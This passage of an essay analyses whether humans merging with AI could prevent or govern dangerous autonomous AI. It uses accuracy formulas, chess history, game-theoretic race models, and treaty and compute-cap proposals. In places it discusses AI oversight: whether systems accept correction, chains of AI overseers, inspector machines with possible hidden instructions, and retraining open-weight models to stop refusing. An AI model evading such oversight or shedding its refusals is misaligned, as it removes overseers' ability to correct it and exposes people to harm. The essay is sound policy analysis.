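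The doctors help only when they are right together in cases where the AI is wrong more often than they are wrong together in cases where it is right. If a is the AI's accuracy and d is each doctor's, this means

(1 − a)d² > a(1 − d)².

To help an AI that is right 90% of the time, the doctors must each be right more than 75% of the time. To help one that is right 99% of the time, they must each be right more than about 91% of the time. People can therefore keep helping after the AI becomes more accurate than they are, but not indefinitely if it keeps improving and they don't.

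### Human-computer teams in chess

This sequence has already happened in chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The following year, in León, Spain, he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each player had a computer to consult during the games. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had removed much of his advantage in calculating tactics.

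In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. In a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, Garry Kasparov credited their skill at directing the computers. He wrote that a weak player with a computer and a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a computer and a worse method.

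That advantage faded as chess programs improved. A person who overrules a modern program is far more likely to make the move worse than better. People still play correspondence chess, where they have days for each move and may consult programs, but almost all top-level games end in draws.

People went on improving human-computer chess teams for at least eight years after a computer beat the world champion, so a program that surpasses the best human overall does not immediately make every human contribution useless. It also has to become better at the particular things that people were correcting. Chess is an easy case for machines because it has fixed rules and an undisputed result. The human contribution could last longer in work where people disagree about what counts as success.

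### Programmers at Google

Software engineering had not gone as far as chess by October 2026. Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

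Amdahl's formula helps explain how AI can write most of the code without transforming the pace of work. If all changes used to take the same amount of time, and 12% of them now take none while the rest take as long as before, the work would go only 1/0.88, or about 1.14, times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 88%. But people still have to review the code, and Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls reviewing the next bottleneck.

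The 88% figure is evidence against the claim that people already add nothing to this kind of work. It does not measure how much they contribute, because it counts changes instead of hours. A change counts as needing a person whether that person wrote one sentence of instruction or programmed for a day. The figure also does not show how well the AI would have done alone. A company may involve a person because the AI would otherwise make a mistake, or because the company wants somebody to be responsible.

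The situation may also be changing quickly. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said in late November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, so people are still part of the process. Faster progress with people involved is consistent with both the hope for partnership and the bottleneck argument, because a process can speed up even if people are slowing it down.

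### Supervision without merging

A person can supervise an AI system without joining in every step, as a manager does with employees. If supervision takes up 0.1% of the work and the AI is 100 times as fast as a person, the two together are about 91 times as fast, close to the speed of the AI alone. This largely solves the problem of speed but gives up the merger, because an AI system that carries out long tasks while somebody reads its reports is autonomous AI with a supervisor. Its safety depends on whether the supervisor notices trouble and whether the system accepts correction.

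niplav considers an arrangement between the two. Designers could find the parts of an AI system most likely to develop dangerous goals and replace them with human thinking. People with brain-computer interfaces might do the long-term planning, for example, and leave short-term planning to the AI. Long-term plans involve relatively few decisions, so even 10 bits per second could be enough for them. A fast interface might also let a person follow the AI's reasoning as it happens and spot undesirable thoughts. This is a better use of a human than approving thousands of small steps. But if AI becomes much better than people at long-term planning, a rival that lets the AI plan will have the stronger system.

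### Judgment and legitimacy

People can contribute to some decisions even when a machine is more accurate than they are. An architect designing a house for a family has to find out what the family wants, however intelligent the architect is. The same is true of many political decisions. But an AI system can ask people what they want, so they can have a part in these decisions without merging with AI.

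Having a human in the system may also make its decisions legitimate. Defendants may accept a prison sentence from a judge that they would not accept from a program, even if the program made fewer errors. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing human-AI teams with people working alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In those settings, a system without a human may be unusable, however capable it is. But a ban on full automation protects the human role only where everyone respects it, and a rival who ignores it can still build the faster system.

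### What a true merger might change

No experiment has tested a true merger. Studies usually have a person look at an AI system's answer on a screen and decide whether to accept it. A merged person might sense how certain the AI was, as people sense that a memory is vague, and so avoid overruling it in the wrong cases. The evidence on simpler versions of this idea is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, teams whose AI gave explanations had larger gains over people alone.

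There is a limit to what better communication could achieve. Suppose a merged person always knew which half to trust when the two disagreed. The pair would then be wrong only when both halves were wrong. If a is the AI's accuracy and r is the chance that the person is right when the AI is wrong, the pair's accuracy would be

a + (1 − a)r.

For the fake hotel reviews, if the errors were independent, this would be 73% + 27% × 55%, or about 88%. The actual teams managed 69%, so a perfect connection could turn a loss into a large gain. But the room for improvement shrinks as the AI gets better. If the AI is right 99% of the time, even a perfect connection to a perfect partner can add only one percentage point. That point would matter if the remaining errors included the catastrophic ones, but the person would have to recognize errors that a far more capable system had missed.

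## Why others would still build autonomous AI

The weakness of the human part matters only if somebody builds AI that works without one. To a limited extent, people already have. Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model on December 1 and advertises that it carries out long, multi-step tasks autonomously. In one demonstration, it wrote a complete chess program from a 31-word request with no further human input. The third premise is the stronger claim that people will keep building such systems, and make them powerful enough to be dangerous, even when they could merge with AI instead.

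### What builders gain by leaving the human out

Anyone who has trained an AI system can copy it. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that even an AGI that was expensive to develop could spread quickly, because the copies would be cheap. A company needs only enough computers to run a thousand copies of an AI system, but to get a thousand merged engineers it has to find a thousand people who will consent to an implant, and any of them may later resign.

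The copies also write much faster than people can. Amazon's standard service runs Ergo at more than 400 tokens a second, and a preview version reaches 2,200, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so the standard version can write roughly a million words an hour.

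In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that such advantages will keep people from settling for AI that only gives advice. A tool AI computes an answer and leaves a person to act on it, as Google Maps does with directions, while an agent AI takes the action itself. Holden Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could be extraordinarily useful as a tool and far safer than an agent. Branwen's first objection is that the human is a bottleneck, which would also be true of merged humans wherever the human half has to approve an action. Branwen adds that people mostly want results, so someone using Google Maps would rather be at the destination than have excellent advice about the route.

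Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the point on a scale where "safe" turns into "unsafe", to within a thousandth of the scale's length. With examples picked at random, it needs on the order of 1,000. If it picks each example itself, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only ten. A merged system could learn this way too, but its AI half would have to make most of the choices without consulting the person. This is a weaker reason to expect dangerous AI than the economic argument, because a program can pick its own training examples without being free to act outside the laboratory.

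Competition strengthens the economic argument. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect autonomous systems to dominate wherever stakes are high, opponents are competing and decisions have to be fast. Even long-term investors gain by trading faster than their competitors. Sotala and Yampolskiy also described the US military's aim of moving operators from "in the loop", where a person orders each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where the person supervises and steps in if something goes wrong. Operators of some missile defenses already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. An implant might shorten their reaction time, but an enemy that had removed its operators would still be faster.

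The last step to full autonomy can be small. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention robots that detect snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have come to trust the robot and fire where it points, their decision to fire is already a formality, and arming the robot only removes that decision.

Some people would have reasons unrelated to speed. Miller pointed out that someone who is dying, or losing a war, might release a dangerous AGI because a small chance of rescue is better than near-certain death. Others might free an AI because they think advanced minds deserve freedom. Merging does little to weaken either motive, although uploading might appeal to some people who are dying.

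Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters, such as hackers taking over a fleet of drones, may slow the move to autonomous AI, but thinks the pressure to build it will always be there. Fear restrains builders most when they would bear the loss themselves. A trading firm that could lose its own money has a good reason to keep a person watching its AI. A laboratory whose AI might harm the whole world would bear only a small part of that harm, so it has less reason to be careful than if it bore all of it.

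### Who could do it in late 2026

Very few organizations can train a model as capable as the best closed models. The developer of a closed model lets customers use it but keeps its weights, the numbers it learned in training, private. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and train it further without the developer's permission.

Several developers published the weights of large models in the last three months. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored the model at 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that no open-weight model had previously scored so high relative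 to the frontier. The model has roughly three trillion parameters (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*), too many for a home computer, but a company can rent the hardware to run it.

The French company Mistral released the weights of its one-trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. It had trained the model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). That is about 5.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $29 million at an assumed $5 an hour, before salaries and failed experiments. Many governments and large companies could afford several times as much.

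Some of the demand comes from a wish for independence. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral is pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests in cybersecurity tests, the highest rate Mistral measured among open models. But someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

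Amazon's own tests show how far behind the open models are. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed on the first attempt.

| Model | Weights | Software engineering | Very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 85% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 81% | 45% |
| Ergo | Open | 65% | 21% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 59% | 13% |
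| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 (previous generation) | Closed | 55% | 7% |

Amazon designed these tests and sells one of the models, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. Still, the two best open models beat a closed model from the previous generation, but all the open models are far behind the current closed models on very long tasks, which matter most for autonomy. If a dangerous ability appears, a few laboratories with closed models will probably have it first, and many more people could have it about one model generation later.

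### Whether merging would reduce the demand

An advocate of merging can answer that it would supply many of the things people build autonomous AI to get. Someone who can think with an AI system's knowledge and speed has less need to hand the thinking over to an autonomous one. With fewer customers, autonomous AI would attract less investment and improve more slowly.

This is plausible where people want to do the thing themselves. A composer may want to hear more possibilities in her own head rather than receive a finished symphony, and a student who wants to understand a proof gains nothing from an agent that understands it for him. It is also plausible where the work consists of a few important decisions that somebody has to answer for, such as whether to operate on a patient. Here the person's time is a small part of the cost, and patients may insist on a human surgeon.

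Merging is a much less plausible substitute for autonomous AI in work that people want to be rid of. It makes a person better at driving or sorting invoices, but most people would rather not do either. It also fails as a substitute where human attention is scarce. Branwen notes that the US Air Force found it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. Merged pilots might each handle more aircraft, but the Air Force would still have to find and keep them.

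Cost is another reason to build autonomous AI. Amazon reports that Ergo takes an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 on each of its software engineering tasks. If a merged engineer costs $100 an hour, having them spend 51 seconds on a task would double its cost. This may be worth it, since Ergo fails about a third of these tasks, but paying for the engineer's time gains less as failures become rarer.

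Merging could even increase the demand for autonomous AI. In Bashkansky's sketch, a woman wears a headband to direct an agent that works without her, and people who can direct agents more easily will probably use more of them. Customers who merge would also help pay to train the AI they merge with, which its maker could then sell as an autonomous product at little extra cost. Losing investment to merging would slow autonomous AI only if the AI made for merging were useless on its own, which might be true of an extension built like a brain.

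### Restraint with two builders

Even builders who would all prefer a world without powerful autonomous AI may each decide to build it. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each build it or hold back. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 5 by building autonomous AI and 4 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 2 each, although they would each have got 4 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not help unless something makes the countries keep it.

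Suppose merging brings a country benefits worth 1.5, but only if it holds back from building autonomous AI. Adding 1.5 to the payoffs for holding back gives a different game.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5.5, 5.5 | 1.5, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

Each country now does best by doing the same as the other. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The countries no longer have a reason to cheat, but each may still build for fear that the other will. A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do so. Countries need less trust as merging becomes more attractive. With benefits of 1.8, a 20% chance is enough, and above 2 each country should hold back whatever the other does.

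It gets harder to trust that everyone will hold back from building autonomous AI as the number of potential builders grows. If any one of ten others could spoil the outcome, and each decides independently, then each must be about 93% likely to hold back to give a 50% chance that all ten do.

All of this holds only if a country that builds autonomous AI loses the benefits of merging. If it can build autonomous AI and also merge its citizens, it gets the extra 1.5 in every cell, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Merging promotes restraint only to the extent that it replaces autonomous AI, which it doesn't do for many uses.

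A one-sided merger may also achieve nothing. If only A merges, B's payoffs are still those in the first table, so B builds. A expects this and builds too, because building gives it 2 and holding back gives it 1.5. If the benefit were above 2, A would hold back, but B would still build.

### A race between teams

Builders also choose how carefully to build. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this choice as a race among n teams to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

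A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up stops trying when

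s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. Averaging over all possible leads gives the risk of disaster, which is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is at most e. The table uses this formula and the longer one that Armstrong and colleagues derive for larger μ.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Risk of disaster |
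|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 54% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. It is safer when skill matters more, because a team then gains relatively little by skimping on precautions. Knowing how skilled the teams are makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and both e and μ at 1, the risk would be only 50% if no team knew anyone's skill, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this state of ignorance, but published test scores have since made it much easier to see who is ahead.

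If merging increases the leading team's lead, the model predicts a safer race. With e at 1, a lead of 0.2 means an 80% risk. If merging adds 0.5 to the lead, the risk falls to 30%, and if it adds 0.8, the leader can choose complete safety. But if the runner-up merges, the race can become more dangerous. Suppose the runner-up starts 0.5 behind, when the risk is 50%, and merging adds 0.4 to its skill. The lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. Merging by the runner-up makes the race safer only if it adds more than twice the original gap, because the runner-up then leads by more than its rival did.

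If merging strengthens all the teams, its effect on the risk depends on how it changes the gaps in skill between them. Adding the same amount to every team's skill leaves the risk unchanged. Doubling every team's skill doubles the gaps, which lowers the risk from 83% to 67% with five teams and e at 1. If implants help weak teams most and halve the gaps, the risk rises to 92%. Implants sold on the open market might well narrow the gaps in this way, because every team could buy them.

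Merging could also increase enmity. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the bioethicist George Annas and colleagues, who argue that genetic engineering of humans would eventually lead to war between the engineered and the unmodified. Even much milder hostility toward merged humans would matter. With a lead of 0.4, increasing enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 20% to 60%.

The model ends when the first team wins. This is reasonable if the winner's AI is powerful enough to prevent others from building one. Otherwise, a merged team may win safely, and the runner-up could still finish an unsafe AI a year later.

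### The most optimistic builder

Well-meaning builders can still do harm if they judge independently. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, just one member who overestimates its value enough will still take it, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

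Suppose the true value of building some autonomous AI is −1, and each judge's estimate differs from it by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single judge has a 16% chance of wrongly estimating that the value is positive. With four judges, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%.

Smarter judges would presumably make smaller errors, which would help a great deal. The last column of the table shows the result if merging halves everyone's errors.

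| Judges | Normal errors | Errors half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

About 30 of the better judges produce the same danger as four ordinary ones. But this assumes everyone able to build the AI has merged. If 15 of the 20 merge and five don't, the chance that somebody builds it is 70%, and it would be 58% with the five alone. The spread of open-weight models makes holdouts likely.

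Intelligence may also improve these judgments less than assumed in the table. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb possible, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on such a bomb, so he told colleagues, which started the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. He had misjudged the intentions and progress of a secretive rival, and greater intelligence does not supply missing information. If merged people all relied on the same AI model, they would also make similar errors. That would make a lone optimist less likely, but if the model's estimates were too optimistic, everyone's would be.

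It might help more if the judges understood the curse. A rational judge considers what it would mean to be the only one in favor, and so requires a higher estimate of the AI's value before acting. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, where values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, two judges should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. Judges can make this adjustment without communicating, though each needs a rough idea of how many others there are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that ordinary people can reason this way in practice, so merged humans might have an advantage. But the adjustment would not restrain a builder who ignores it or who wants the AI for private gain.

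*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not support the case against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that societies used to be too hostile to independent action, so the curse pushed them in the right direction. The historical record is also a poor guide to actions that could destroy the society keeping it, because no historians would be left to record the disaster.

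## Whether augmented humans could govern autonomous AI

Builders who would otherwise race may still obey a law on autonomous AI if they expect their rivals to obey it too. One reply to the objection is that augmented humans would be better at agreeing on such a law, detecting violations and enforcing it. Merging would then protect even people who never merge, because a ban on dangerous AI protects everyone while it holds.

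The reply that augmented humans could govern autonomous AI is strong if governments fail to control AI because the job is too hard for unaugmented humans. It is much weaker if they fail because they distrust one another, have no authority over one another, or do not want to act.

### Four steps of governing

To control autonomous AI, governments have to agree on a rule, detect activity that might break it, verify what that activity is, and enforce the rule.

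Agreement is partly an intellectual problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt think no clear line separates narrow AI from AGI and that attempts to draw one have failed. Augmented lawyers and engineers might write a definition that is harder to evade. But a government can fully understand a rule and still reject it because it expects to lose by it. The first country to develop AGI could gain an immense economic and military advantage, so when some countries hold back, others may have more reason to go ahead. Lack of understanding among diplomats is not the main reason countries have found it very difficult to cooperate on nuclear disarmament and climate change.

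Greater intelligence helps most with detecting secret AI projects. These projects leave traces in electricity use, chip purchases and researchers' careers, which augmented analysts could piece together better. AGI may need much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons, which makes it harder to detect. But Sotala and Yampolskiy note that advanced research tends to require large investments, which even modest surveillance might reveal. Still, analysts can study only the records they can get, and the people hiding a project might be augmented too.

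Verification means finding out which suspicions are correct. Suppose analysts watch 1,000 data centers, five of which are breaking the rule. If they flag 95% of the guilty centers and 5% of the innocent ones, only about 9% of the roughly 55 flagged centers are guilty. If augmented analysts cut the false alarms to 1%, about a third of the flagged centers are guilty. That is a large improvement, but inspectors still have to go inside to settle the remaining cases, and a government can refuse to let them in.

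Enforcement depends least on intelligence. Let d be the chance that others detect and verify a violation, and e the chance that they then stop and punish it. A violator gains G if it succeeds and loses L if the others stop it. On average, cheating does not pay when

de × L ≥ (1 − de) × G, which means de ≥ G/(G + L).

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, the chance that a cheater is both caught and punished has to be at least 50% to deter cheating. Suppose augmentation raises the chance of detection from 60% to 95%. If a detected cheater has an 80% chance of being punished, the combined chance rises from 48% to 76%, and the rule now deters cheating. If the chance of punishment after detection is only 40%, the combined chance rises from 24% to 38%, and even perfect detection would raise it only to 40%. If the gain is ten times as large as the penalty, the combined chance has to be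 about 91%, and a state that expects superintelligence to make it invulnerable may consider the gain that large.

The value of e depends on whether other governments are willing to impose sanctions or risk a war. Augmented officials might find less damaging ways to stop a project, such as sabotaging its computers. But enforcement can be dangerous. Miller argued that a country losing the race to AGI might launch a nuclear first strike, even if it expected most of its own people to die in the retaliation.

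### Machine inspectors and a single authority

Carl Shulman, whose work Sotala and Yampolskiy summarize, suggested that AI could make verification easier. Narrow AI could search the results of mass surveillance for signs of forbidden projects. Machines could also serve as treaty inspectors, with unlimited access to a country's facilities but able to communicate only information about violations. A human inspector who visits a weapons laboratory learns its secrets, and a merged inspector might remember them even better.

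Each government would have to trust the inspecting machine, which might contain a hidden instruction from its builder. Augmented engineers could perhaps examine the machine more thoroughly. But if a narrow AI system is enough for the job, unaugmented people can use it too, and the gain comes more from the tool than from augmentation.

Augmentation might matter more for supervising AI that is far more capable than people. Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain in which humans check an AGI slightly above their own level, that AGI checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to superintelligence. If each overseer can check a system up to 1.5 times as capable as itself, overseeing a system ten times as capable as an unaugmented person takes six links, or four if augmentation doubles human ability. If each link has a 90% chance of holding, the shorter chain raises the chance that every link holds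 from 53% to 66%. Armstrong acknowledged that a link might fail because one system misjudges a smarter one, which could still happen in a shorter chain.

Other writers proposed that AGIs of similar ability should police one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that this protects people against a few bad systems but not against a flaw that most AGIs share, so the AGIs doing the policing would already have to be aligned.

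Shulman thought that reliable machine inspectors could help to establish a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a world government. A singleton would solve the coordination problem because it could make one rule for the whole world and enforce it without bargaining with rival states. But creating one by consent would require the kind of agreement that countries have so far been unable to reach. A group of augmented people could instead create one by force, but they would need overwhelming power, and nobody would be able to check how they used it. Musk hoped in 2017 for the opposite, a world in which billions of merged humans restrain one another.

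### Banning a combination of abilities

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposed banning AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. This rule does not depend on augmentation. It would allow AI systems with any two of the three properties, such as a program that designs proteins better than any chemist but can do nothing else, or a general assistant that a person directs. Aguirre calls such systems tools and thinks they can bring most of the benefits people want from AI.

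He would have governments enforce the ban mainly by limiting computing power. Developers would report how much computation they use to train and run their models, and the law would set hard caps on both. To help enforce the caps, chip makers would build security features like those in modern phones into AI chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if nobody can prove carelessness. Safe harbors from this liability would encourage companies to build weaker or more controllable systems.

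Augmented regulators might be better at judging whether a product has crossed the line. This has become harder since 2025, because agents that finish long software projects unaided have moved closer to having all three properties. But Aguirre says the key missing ingredient is political and social will, which he expects to come from many people realizing what AI companies are doing.

Merging would also create a difficult case for Aguirre's rule, because a merged human would be autonomous, general and more intelligent than other people. If regulators exempt merged humans because a person is involved, a company could attach a nominal human to an autonomous system and call the result merged. If they judge only the AI component, they may have to ban what makes the person superhuman. Aguirre's precedents for restraint include limits on bioengineering humans, so a society that accepts his argument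 may also want to restrict some kinds of augmentation.

### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, whose governments would form an executive council and could admit others. The researchers estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

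The treaty would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

The coalition would track down existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years for a run of 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster would not be much use for a run that size.

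Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows what would happen if the trend continued.

| Years of further research | Operations for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months |
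| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days |

The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The coalition would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers. These checks are feasible partly because few people can do such research, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

Augmentation could help the coalition's analysts and inspectors, but it could also weaken the treaty. If implants enabled a million more people to do advanced AI research, the coalition would have far more people to watch. Augmented researchers might also find better algorithms sooner. Merged people would need AI chips to think, so inspectors would have to either monitor part of their minds or leave a large supply of chips unmonitored.

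Scher and colleagues believed in late 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They warned that if somebody had already trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control how AI is run as well as how it is trained, which would be more invasive. Mistral has since released Large 4, which anyone can download. On the assumption about chip speed used above, its 5.8 million chip-hours come to about 10^25 operations, ten times the proposed maximum. Large 4 may not be dangerous in this sense, but if a later downloadable model were, a treaty on training could not recall it.

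If a government ignores the rules, the treaty relies on export controls and sanctions, and then on stronger measures to disrupt its projects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with measures that increase transparency and confidence between countries.

### Limits relative to people

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their proposal gives human augmentation a direct part in regulation. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A laboratory would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards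 before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

Unlike a fixed cap on AI capability, a relative limit rises as people are augmented, because more capable people can presumably supervise more capable AI. This gives a laboratory that wants to build stronger AI a reason to support human enhancement.

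If human ability sets the limit on how capable autonomous AI may be, the effect of merging depends on whose ability counts. A few thousand merged engineers would hardly change a limit based on the average person. If the limit is based on the most capable merged human, it can rise while everyone else falls further behind the AI they are supposed to control.

Counting merged humans also creates a loop, because their ability comes partly from AI. Let h be the ability of an unaided person and A that of autonomous AI, and suppose that merging adds a fraction g of A to the person. If AI may be up to R times as capable as a merged human, then

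A ≤ R(h + gA), which gives A ≤ Rh/(1 − Rg) when Rg is less than 1.

With R at 1.5, a limit based on unaided people allows AI 1.5 times as capable as a person, while a limit based on merged people allows AI six times as capable if g is 0.5. If g is two thirds or more, there is no limit, because each improvement in AI raises the human standard enough to permit the next. Ability is not really a single number, and OpenAI has not proposed this formula. But anyone who writes a relative limit will have to decide whether intelligence gained from AI counts as human.

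Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman also do not specify the first limit in OpenAI's scheme, who would check that laboratories obey it or what penalty would apply to those that don't. They do tie this limit to people's continued ability to monitor how models behave. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's, *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded that the proposal amounts to no limits. This goes too far, since a public commitment can put pressure on a company, but nobody could yet enforce the proposal as a rule without the missing details.

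OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Developers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. The measure applies to a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from large amounts of text.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure of its perplexity scores but pointed out that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently.

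Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's answer on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, arguing that laboratories must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he sees drawbacks in a cap on loss. Loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, companies could game it, and a cap would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards to write code or solve problems.

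Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that this result can be assumed to hold for closed models, but if it does, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. A cap could still give people more time, but it would not keep the gap between AI and people constant, whether or not those people were augmented.

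### Law and diplomacy in December 2026

Laboratories cannot supply the missing authority by themselves. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in September that enforcing safety standards requires international coordination. The following month, Newton's *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (2026) reported from a conference where several speakers wanted to limit how intelligent AI may become. Newton noted that no single laboratory or country could impose such limits, that the means of enforcing them did not exist, and that the US government opposed them. AI leaders had just signed an accord with President Trump, but it was only "morally binding". Anthropic had also adopted the idea of having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI had said it would follow. These evaluators may eventually serve as checkers.

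Congress has not passed a law to fill the gap. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, but none was law as of December 4. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that, according to the US treasury secretary, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Even a firm agreement on this would not limit how capable AI becomes.

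### Whether the rules need augmented people

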